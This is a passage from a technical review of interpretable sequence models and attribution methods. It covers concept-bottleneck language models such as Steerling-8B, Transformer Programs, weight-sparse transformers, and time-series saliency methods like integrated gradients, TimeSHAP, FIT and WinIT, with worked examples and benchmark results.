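With two cells, the plot becomes a plane with arrows. One such plot revealed a rule that the usual hand-written models lacked. In those models, the value of the chosen option falls towards zero when it brings no reward. In the network, it moved towards the value of the other option. Suppose the monkey values the chosen option at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, and an unrewarded choice moves the chosen option's value a quarter of the way. The usual rule lowers 0.2 to 0.15, but the network's rule raises it to 0.3, so an unrewarded choice can make an option more attractive. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a hand-written model, the model predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with the usual rule, and almost as well as the network.

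Plots work only for networks with one or two cells. For larger networks, the researchers approximate each update with a weighted sum, a surrogate that can miss curved relationships. For the human data, they analysed networks with three or four cells this way, but networks with 5 to 20 cells predicted people's choices best.

### Readable steps and meaningful variables

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, distinguish two problems that these designs solve to different degrees. A model is structurally opaque if people cannot follow its computation, and semantically opaque if they cannot express the steps in terms experts in the field use.

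Their example is an engineer who wants to predict machine failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress (accumulated exposure to heat) and wear. A model with a simple linear update is easy to follow, but it won't help the engineer if its variables are arbitrary mixtures of readings. Another model might have a variable for each of the engineer's concepts but connect them through a dense neural network. The engineer could then see how much thermal stress the model had recorded, but not how this affected its estimate of wear.

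A tree that tests "memory cell 3 > 0.4" has little structural opacity, since anyone can carry out the test, but it is semantically opaque until someone finds out what cell 3 stands for. RETAIN has nearly the opposite problem, because its contributions belong to named diagnoses and drugs, but the weights behind them come from a computation that people can't follow.

In a sequence model, a variable also has to keep its meaning from one step to the next. The model can work out overheating from the current temperature at each step, but thermal stress builds up, so an error in one update carries over into the next. De Felice and colleagues warn that the match between variable and concept could decay exponentially. If a stored value had a 2% chance of losing its meaning at each step, it would have only a 36% chance of keeping it for 50 steps.

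This can happen even when every test is readable, as in the small ReMeDe tree. Its one memory cell stands for the sign of the first input, but when that input is very close to zero, the noise that follows can give the cell the wrong sign. Someone who had correctly worked out the cell's meaning from larger inputs would then misread it.

De Felice and colleagues propose using training to give a model's internal variables meanings chosen in advance. They would penalise the model for wrong predictions, for wrong current values of named concepts, and for wrong values of those concepts at later steps. Designers could also restrict how the values change, for example by preventing thermal stress from falling while a machine is overheating. Applying this approach to a recurrent tree would mean training one memory cell to match measurements of thermal stress.

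This is a blueprint, and it needs labels that most datasets lack. De Felice and colleagues suggest labelling only some of the time steps or using language models for part of the labelling. They accept that accuracy may suffer if the chosen concepts leave out something important. Letting some information bypass the concepts can help, but it makes part of the model opaque again.

### Looking for the meaning after training

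Others think people can find out what a model's variables mean once it has been trained. Barbiero and colleagues give this view some support by defining any function as interpretable in principle, provided someone finds a translation between its variables and human terms. They suggest using the scientific method to look for one. For example, in their work on the monkey, Ji-An and colleagues noticed a pattern in a trained network, stated it as a rule and showed that the rule improved a model written by hand.

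De Felice and colleagues, who include Barbiero, reply that such methods mainly reduce structural opacity and leave users to connect what they see to their own concepts, which may not be possible. They also argue that an explanation is a different model from the one making the predictions, so the patterns it shows may not be the ones the predictive model uses. They still think post-hoc methods can suggest useful concepts and expose a reliance on misleading correlations.

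The objection that an explanation is a different model from the one it explains holds for surrogates, but not for reading the leaves of a ReMeDe tree or plotting a one-cell network, which both show the model itself. The worry that a state may match no concept is more serious. If someone named a state in the film-review network "negation" because it follows "not" and "never", the name would be wrong whenever the state followed "Italian".

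Training with labels doesn't remove this risk either. A memory cell can match thermal stress on the training data but not on a new machine. But the label defines what the cell is supposed to mean, so an auditor who can measure thermal stress on the new machine can count how often the cell is wrong. If someone finds a name after training, they also have to devise the test, as Ji-An and colleagues did for the monkey's rule.

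## Transformers and language models built to be read

Training a model's variables on named concepts requires labels, and a language model needs them for almost every subject people write about. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, used other language models to produce these labels and then used them to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the model works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built the model, so most of the evidence about it comes from their own tests.

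Steerling is a concept bottleneck, like the model that Furby and colleagues gave to dermatologists, but it adds a side channel for information that no named concept covers. Gao and colleagues call such designs hybrids.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they built one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and had a language model tag each chunk. This produced 14 million different tags, which they grouped into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the final list to label about 11 billion chunks of training text.

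The labels are noisy. A language model rated the smaller model's labels 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means a concept is moderately present in the text.

A language model can also invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. Nine people first saw lists of words typical of the text labelled with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, in 27% they were unsure, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing who or what had written them:

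| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject area | 2.08 |

The library's names did better than names people wrote themselves. But this part of the study covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and it compared the names with labelled text rather than with the trained model. A concept's name could fit the text well while the concept stood for something else inside Steerling. To check this, the researchers had a language model compare each name with the tokens the concept makes most likely. The average match was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 is a partial match and 4 is a good match with some noise.

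### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order. For each position, its 32 Transformer layers compute a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would score each possible token y by multiplying h by a list of weights W_y, number by number, and adding up the products, with higher scores making tokens more likely.

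Steerling first passes h through a concept module. One small network gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1, and the module keeps the 32 strongest. Another network does the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels, and the module keeps 128 of those. Each concept also has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers, K_i if it is named and U_j if it isn't. The module computes

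```
named     = k_1 K_1 + k_2 K_2 + …
unnamed   = u_1 U_1 + u_2 U_2 + …
remainder = h − named − unnamed

score of y = W_y · named + W_y · unnamed + W_y · remainder
```

where k_i and u_j are the activations. The last step only multiplies and adds, so applying it to each part separately and adding the results gives exactly the same score as applying it to the whole.

Suppose the model is filling the gap in "The nurse testified against the ___" and each list has only two numbers. Let h be (2, 1), with weights of (3, 1) for "defendant" and (1, 2) for "doctor":

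| Part | Activation × list | Score for "defendant" | Score for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials (named) | 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 0) | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Medical care (named) | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.4 × (0.5, 1) = (0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 7.0 | 4.0 |

"Defendant" scores 3.0 higher than "doctor". The criminal-trials concept adds 3.2 to this lead and the remainder adds 0.3, while the medical-care concept reduces it by 0.5. The unnamed concept adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice.

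### How much bypasses the named concepts

The parts in the table add up to h because the remainder makes up the difference, so the module passes on exactly the numbers it received. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows this in a diagram of Steerling, where the last steps subtract the concept information and then add it back. Even randomly chosen concepts would give an exact split, with a larger remainder, so exactness alone does not show that the concepts matter.

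This also complicates the test that Gao and colleagues propose, in which changing a readable part must change the output. If someone set the criminal-trials activation to 0 and the module recalculated the remainder, the remainder would grow by (1.6, 0) and both scores would stay the same. The edit changes the scores only if the remainder keeps its old value.

The size of the remainder therefore matters, and training reduces it. The unnamed concepts learn to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, and the model has to make some training predictions without the remainder, which is dropped at random. On held-out text, named and unnamed concepts together made up 87.6% of the score, measured by absolute value, so about 12% bypassed the concepts altogether. Madsen and colleagues do not report the share that bypasses the named concepts, which is larger. In the example above, it would be 1.7 out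 of 7.0 for "defendant", or 24%.

People can name some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. These names could be wrong, like those Wang and Niepert gave to the states of their film-review network, because nothing in training ties the concept to the name.

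The evidence on whether Steerling needs the remainder is mixed. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without one, its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for a model with a remainder. Guessing would score 0.25, so the loss was large, and they kept the remainder.

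### Concepts that carry more than their names

A named concept can also contain information that its name leaves out, a problem known as leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to a score would be correct, but a reader would not know that the contribution partly reflected gender.

To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's predicted activations with the true labels during training. In a small trial, the match between names and tokens scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the true labels were phased out completely, compared with 3.7 when the labels replaced half the predictions. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but that penalty would not detect gender hidden inside "sports".

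Even a direct measure of leakage can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four concept bottlenecks for images by how much more information each predicted concept gives about the answer than the concept's true value would. The standard design scored 0.052 and the lowest-scoring one 0.002, but the latter leaked so little because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

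### The scaling study

To find out what a language model loses by being readable, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each with and without the concept module. One kind generated one token at a time, and the other filled in blocks as Steerling does. The researchers say the study spans three orders of magnitude of compute, but the runs that can be compared directly span a much smaller range. The largest of these runs used 17 times as much compute as the smallest among models without the module, and 31 times as much among models with it. Training Steerling took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

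They conclude that the module changes how fast the models improve with scale by a small, fixed amount, so the gap in performance is not constant. For models that write one token at a time, ten times the compute reduced prediction error on held-out text (measured by the training loss) by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For the block-filling models, the reductions were 11% and 15%.

The models with concepts therefore improved slightly faster, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to a disadvantage that shrinks with size. Every model uses the same library, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's. The study gives no sign that the performance penalty grows with size. Measuring the penalty at Steerling's size would require a second model trained on the same data without the module, and Madsen and colleagues do not report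 one.

Four measures of interpretability improved with compute in both kinds of model:

- how accurately the model detected named concepts
- how well it separated named from unnamed concepts
- how much of the score came from concepts
- how well the names matched the tokens that each concept made likely

Training rewards the first three directly, so the fourth is more surprising. The improvement wasn't steady during Steerling's own training, as named and unnamed concepts began to overlap much more in the last third of the main run. Further training reduced the overlap, but it nearly doubled when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

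On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is within about 10% of their average, as its builders say. The version trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five similar models.

The concept module may not be the main reason for these gaps. Madsen and colleagues hid too many tokens late in the main run, which lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter from its best, and the training text contained little mathematics or code. Later training repaired some of the damage. The comparison models are also small and mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so these results provide little evidence of how much readability would lower the performance of today's strongest models.

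### Changing the concepts

If the concepts drive the output, adding one to the model's internal activity should change what it writes. After the main training run, the model did not respond to about a third of the concepts, generally less common ones, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added them. They then trained it specifically to respond to added concepts.

A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2, giving it 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before this extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. Adding concepts directly therefore expressed them more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse writing.

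In a forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B*, one commenter warned that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing concepts could correct medical mistakes. They gave Steerling short descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the main set, written by a doctor, it detected 47 of 132 emergencies. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of emergency and changed their activations. The best of their main settings, which turned these concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 missed cases but caused Steerling to miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, so choosing relevant concepts gave no measurable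 advantage.

A post-hoc method worked better on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Basu and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on emergencies it had recognised and emergencies it had missed, then added the difference to its activity while it generated answers. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed cases and made 4 of 65 correct ones wrong.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Steerling. The Qwen model had learned to follow instructions, but Guide Labs had initially released only a base model, which had not. The experiment also tested whether people can use the concepts to fix errors, which is harder than using them to describe an output. Still, changing concepts that seemed relevant did not reliably change the decision in the right direction.

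### The layers that compute the concepts

The concept module reads h only after 32 layers have computed it, and those layers are as opaque as any other Transformer's. Steerling's split can therefore show that the criminal-trials concept raised the score for "defendant", but not why the layers activated that concept. RETAIN has a similar limit because, although its sum is exact, opaque recurrent networks compute the weights.

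The problem is worse when the answer takes several steps. If a model completes "17 × 24 =" with "408", the split may show a large contribution from a concept for multiplication, but it cannot show how the layers calculated the number. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts mostly describe what a passage is about.

They reply that interpretability in their sense is "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and does not mean that people can understand every part of the model. The guarantee holds for the arithmetic of the last step, but many audits concern the earlier steps. For example, a patient's race could affect which medical concepts the layers activate even if no concept for race contributed to the score, and an auditor who saw only the split would miss this.

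### Transformers that convert into code

Some researchers have made the layers themselves readable, in much smaller models. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict a Transformer so that software can turn it into Python code after training.

Ordinary Transformer layers mix all their information in one long list of numbers. In a Transformer Program, each part of a layer reads a few separate variables and writes its result to a new one. Most variables take one of a fixed set of values, such as a position or a letter. An attention head follows a table that says which value to look for, given the value it has. To reverse a list of four letters, one head is enough:

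```
at position 1, copy the letter from position 4
at position 2, copy the letter from position 3
at position 3, copy the letter from position 2
at position 4, copy the letter from position 1
```

The choices of variables and table entries must be discrete, so training starts with soft, partly random choices and gradually makes them discrete. The resulting code is the model itself, and a programmer can run it, step through it with a debugger and change a line.

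Friedman and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as sorting short lists, counting symbols and matching brackets, and on simple language tasks, including finding names in news text. The models had only a few layers. Accuracy fell on longer lists, and the programs can be long even for simple tasks. Nobody has shown that this method can produce a general language model.

### Transformers with few connections

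Researchers at OpenAI took a less restrictive approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which a person can trace.

To explain how a model did a task, researchers removed as many of its parts as they could while keeping its performance on that task. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then carried this information to the end of the string, where the model used it to choose the closing mark. Across simple tasks like this, the parts that remained formed networks about 16 times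 smaller than those from ordinary models with similar prediction error.

Such an explanation covers steps that Steerling's split leaves opaque, but only for one narrow task at a time. It also requires analysis after training, so the model is easier to explain but not readable from the start. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Steerling has 8 billion parameters.

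They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to a readable part of the first would carry over to the second. Early results were promising. This could avoid the cost of replacing large models with sparse ones, but the sparse model would be an explanation of another model, and people would have to check how faithful it was.

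## Scores for which inputs mattered

A trained LSTM or GRU usually has no named concepts or short list of connections to trace. People most often explain its predictions by calculating attribution scores for how much each input at each time step contributed to the output. This requires no change to the network, but the many ways to calculate the scores give different results even for a network small enough to work through by hand.

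### Four answers for one small network

Consider a recurrent model with one memory cell. At each step it halves the old value, adds the new reading and caps the result at 1:

```
h_t = min(1, 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t)
```

The memory starts at 0, and the output is its value after two steps. If both readings are 0.8, the memory is 0.8 after the first step. At the second step it would reach 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the cap limits it to 1.

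The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in an input. Here the total stays above 1 after any tiny change, so both readings score zero, even though the output would be 0 without them.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a similar capped function to show this weakness and proposed integrated gradients to fix it. The method starts from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

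```
score_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα,   α from 0 to 1
```

At a fraction α of the way from a baseline of two zeros to the actual readings, both readings are 0.8α and the total before the cap is 1.2α. The total reaches the cap at α = 5/6. Until then, the gradient is 0.5 for the first reading, because its effect halves in memory, and 1 for the second. After that, both gradients are 0.

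```
first reading:   0.8 · 0.5 · 5/6 = 0.33
second reading:  0.8 · 1   · 5/6 = 0.67
```

The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for practically any network. The scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline were 0.4 for both readings, the scores would be 0.13 and 0.27, because the output would rise only from 0.6 to 1.

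Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and measures the change in the output. Replacing only the first reading lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, and replacing only the second lowers it from 1 to 0.4, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.6.

An input's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the model's output, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added. The first reading adds 0.4 if it goes in first and 0.2 if it goes in last, so its value is 0.3. The second adds 0.8 if it goes in first and 0.6 if it goes in last, so its value is 0.7. SHAP, the method that did best in Selbæk and Hammer's tests on tabular data, estimates these values.

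| Method | First reading | Second reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) adds groups of inputs in one fixed order, which also gives an exact total. In the example, this method would give the readings scores of 0.4 and 0.6 in one order and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other.

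Sometimes the methods differ much more. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

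### Grouping old events

Scoring only a recurrent network's current input, with the hidden state held fixed, gives that input all the credit. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) therefore calculates Shapley values for past events too, and replaces the events it removes with average values from the training data.

The number of combinations to try doubles with every event, so TimeSHAP groups older events together. It works backwards from the latest event, splitting the sequence at each point into an older and a newer block. At each split, it calculates a Shapley value for both blocks, which takes only four runs of the model. Once the older block's value falls below a threshold, TimeSHAP treats that block as a single event.

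Bento and colleagues used the method on a GRU that detects stolen bank accounts. Grouping cut the median number of events to score from 138.5 to 14. It also made the scores more stable, but over ten runs their standard deviation was still about as large as their average. Grouping can also hide the effects of individual events. If one old event raised the fraud score by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, the block containing them could have a value close to zero.

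The scores were still useful. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score. But in one account with 286 events, the current transaction contributed almost nothing, and the largest contribution came from a change to the account settings four events earlier. Fraud analysts know this pattern, in which a thief changes the settings, logs in and then moves money. The client's age also had high scores, which suggested that the model might treat older clients unfairly. A later audit found that it did raise more false alarms for them.

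### Replacing readings with plausible values

An average or a zero can be a strange thing to put into a sequence. A heart rate of zero in an otherwise healthy record is unlike anything the network met in training, so its response may reveal little about how it treats real patients. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, train a second network to supply plausible values instead. Their method, FIT, scores a new reading by how much of the latest change in the prediction it explains:

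```
score = D(now, before) − D(now, with only this reading)
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 20% to 60% when new readings arrive. If the model is given only the new heart rate, with plausible values in place of the other new readings, it predicts a risk of 50%. The divergence between the 60% and 20% predictions is 0.38, and between the 60% and 50% predictions it is 0.02, so the score for heart rate is 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36. If heart rate alone left the risk at 20%, its score would be zero.

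FIT identified the important readings with an AUROC of 0.80 on artificial data in which the process switched between two states, while no other method exceeded 0.57. But the test suited FIT, because Tonekaboni and colleagues counted a reading as important only at the moment of a switch.

FIT gives a reading credit only for changes at the step when it arrives. In the two-channel version of the delayed-sign task, the first number would score zero, because the output stays at 0 until the trigger. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT to catch such delayed effects. To score a reading at step a for the output at step b, it compares two removals:

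```
score = effect of removing readings a to b
        − effect of removing readings a+1 to b
```

In the delayed-sign task, removing the first channel's values from the first number to the trigger would remove the sign, while removing them from the second number onwards would remove only noise. The difference between these two effects is large, so the first number gets a high importance score. When Leung and colleagues tested a task with a delayed effect, WinIT scored 0.996 and FIT scored 0.002 on a measure of how precisely each method finds the important readings, where 1 is perfect.

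Dynamask works differently. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give every reading a number m between 0 and 1 and blend the reading with the average μ of its neighbours in time:

```
new reading = m · reading + (1 − m) · μ
```

A reading of 140 whose neighbours average 100 becomes 110 when m is 0.25. Gradient descent then adjusts the m values to keep the prediction close to the original while keeping only a chosen fraction of them near 1. The prediction seems to depend on the readings with those high values. One drawback is that if blood pressure has been high and steady for hours, each reading equals the average of its neighbours, so blending changes nothing and none of the readings looks important.

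### Why gradients fade in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early input is a product with one factor for every later step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out that in an LSTM, once the terms that pass through the weight tables have died away, each factor is roughly

```
o_t · (1 − tanh²(c_t)) · f_t
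```

None of the three parts can exceed 1, so the product shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The approximation somewhat exaggerates this shrinkage, since a change can also pass through the store c_t, where only the forget gate f_t scales it at each step. But even a forget gate of 0.9 leaves just 0.5% of the gradient after 50 steps.

A network can retain information about an input even when the gradient with respect to that input vanishes. In the two-cell network for the delayed-sign task, if the first number is −0.3 and five zeros follow, cell p is −0.999 at the trigger, so it has kept the sign. The gradient of p with respect to the first number is about 10⁻¹⁴. For the trigger it is 0.0013, more than 100 billion times larger, although the trigger has no effect on the sign that p holds. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and when a cell holds a bit firmly, small changes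 to the input that set it have almost no effect. The result that Bengio and colleagues proved about training rests on the same property.

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients correctly gives the first number a score of about −1. But software approximates the integral by sampling gradients along the path, typically 20 to 300 of them according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Here nearly all of the change in p happens in the first thousandth of the path, because even a tiny first number makes p settle. Gradients taken at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the way would miss that change and give a total near zero. Comparing the total with the actual change in output would reveal the mistake.

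Ismail and colleagues measured the fading on artificial series with 100 steps and 100 features. Each series was noise except for one block of shifted values that indicated the class. When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between its gradient scores and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the block came earlier, the LSTM's accuracy was close to chance, so its scores can't be used to judge the explanation method.

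They found the same bias in brain scans. An LSTM had to identify the task a person was doing from a scan that continued into a rest period. The rest period contained no usable information, but more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth of inputs came from it. To correct this, they gave the LSTM direct access to all earlier inputs, which shortens the path for the gradient. This raised the overlap in the artificial series to 0.124, but it requires training a different model.

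### Right time step, wrong feature

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten attribution methods more broadly in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 artificial datasets by combining ten arrangements of the informative values with seven kinds of background signal. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers on these datasets and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%.

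The methods generally identified the right time steps but not which features mattered within them. If one feature at a step scored highly, almost all the others did too. For LSTMs, masking the top-scoring inputs lowered accuracy no more clearly than masking inputs at random. The type of network affected the results more than the method did.

The test was somewhat harsh because, as Ismail and colleagues acknowledge, a model may not need every informative feature. If ten features carry the same signal, a network can be accurate while using only three, and scores that correctly identify those three will seem to miss the other seven. This redundancy would not explain high scores for features that contained only noise.

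One proposed fix works with any attribution method. It masks each time step in turn and records the total change in the attribution scores. For the steps that matter most, it then masks one feature at a time and records the change again. The final score is the product of the two changes. For gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the combined measure of precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. The improvement is modest, and the method can require many extra computations. With 50 steps and 50 features, explaining one prediction can take about 2,500 extra sets of scores.

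Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether scores stay the same when a signal moves. They placed the same stretch of real data at the beginning, middle or end of a longer, noisy sequence and compared how the scores ranked its values. On one set of electricity data, agreement for LSTMs was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the method, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For Transformers it was between −0.05 and 0.04. The LSTM's scores could still be consistently wrong, because scores that are always higher for later steps would rank the values in the same order wherever the signal sits.

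### Two models that agree on all real data

More recent work questions what a correct score would even be. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses data in which the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. Suppose it is exactly half, and two models forecast the next value:

```
model A:  x_2
model B:  x_2 + 0.5 · (x_2 − 0.5 x_1)
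```

The bracket in model B is zero for every real sequence, so both models always make the same forecast. For readings of 2 and 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives

| | Forecast | Score of first reading | Score of second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the paper's experiment, the average size of the first reading's score was 0.00 for the model like A and 0.20 for the model like B. The paper counts the 0.20 as an error because the first reading adds nothing once the second is known. It argues that models that agree on all real data should get the same scores.

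The reply is that the score accurately describes the model, even if it doesn't accurately describe the data. If the second sensor fails and sends 0 after a first reading of 2, model A forecasts 0 and model B forecasts −0.5. Model B therefore uses the first reading, and an engineer who worries about broken sensors needs to know that. Integrated gradients also meets its own requirement here, because Sundararajan and colleagues require identical scores only for networks that agree on every possible input, and these two don't.

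Which kind of score is better depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know which readings are informative can use scores that are true to the data, but an auditor checking whether a bail model uses race needs scores that are true to the model. If race and another variable always coincided in the records, as x₁ and x₂ do in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, scores based only on the data could not show which of them the model used.

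Methods that use plausible replacements came closer to the paper's standard. FIT, WinIT and Dynamask all gave the first reading a score of 0.00 in the model like B. A third model added a separate term for the first reading, on data where that reading did not fully determine the second. Avoiding false credit made the three methods almost entirely miss this real influence. FIT and WinIT again gave the first reading 0.00 and Dynamask gave it 0.01, while integrated gradients gave it 0.40.

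The paper also argues that SHAP-type methods confuse direct influence with influence that passes through a later reading. Its results only partly support this. KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, correctly gave the first reading a score of 0.00 when the model used only the second and 0.42 when it used both.

### Masking tests and their weak points

For real data nobody knows the right scores. Researchers therefore mask the inputs with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes more than it does when they mask others. In a time series, masking a single reading removes little information, because its neighbours are similar. Leung and colleagues compared three ways around this:

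- mask every later value of the same measurement
- mask later values until the measurement has clearly changed
- do the same, but with a fixed total number of masked values

Masking every value after a high-scoring reading deletes more data when that reading comes early, so it favours methods that give high scores to early readings. Leung and colleagues found that the choice of masking scheme can change which method looks best, and they recommend reporting results under several schemes.

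In the 2020 benchmark, where the informative inputs were known, the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

Masking can also make a sequence so unusual that the prediction changes for that reason alone. Pandey and colleagues tried to avoid this in their September 2026 benchmark of recommender systems by training two models with the same architecture. One learns from complete histories and supplies the scores. The other learns from histories with about 5% of the items blanked at random, so that blanks are not unusual inputs for it. The researchers sort the items in each history by score, divide them into groups of about 5%, and blank one group at a time in the second model's input. They then correlate each group's average score with the predicted probability after blanking. A correlation of −1 is ideal, because blanking the highest-scoring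 groups should lower the probability most.

| Model | Scores | Videos, 100 items | Videos, 1,000 items | Films, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| Plain Transformer | Raw attention | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Plain Transformer | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Raw attention | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
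| SASRec | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| BERT4Rec | Raw attention | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| BERT4Rec | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| TimeSliver | Its own scores | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.84 |

SASRec and BERT4Rec are Transformers designed for recommendations. Integrated gradients did very well, but Pandey and colleagues report its results only for the convolutional network. TimeSliver, which computes its scores as part of the model, was about as good as the best post-hoc methods on the videos and somewhat worse on the films. The benchmark's lead researcher also led the work on TimeSliver.

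The test's weakness is that it scores items for one model but blanks them in another. Suppose a user watched two similar videos, and the first model relies on one while the second model relies on the other. Perfectly accurate scores for the first model would rank its video highest, but blanking that video would barely affect the second model. Training with blanks makes this more likely because it teaches a model not to depend on any single item. A strong correlation is therefore good evidence that the scores find items useful to this type of model, but weaker evidence that they find the items that matter to the particular model being explained.

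The correlation also uses averages over all test sequences, which can hide poor explanations of individual predictions. In Kechyn's test on sales forecasts, masking inputs in order of their scores changed the forecast by an average of 0.22 more than masking them in random order. But the standard deviation across the 30 products and shops was 0.24, so the average is a poor guide to any one forecast.

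Pandey and colleagues included no recurrent networks. Their results suggest that the 2020 findings were too pessimistic about convolutional networks and some Transformers, but don't show whether anyone can get reliable scores from an LSTM.

### The dispute over attention

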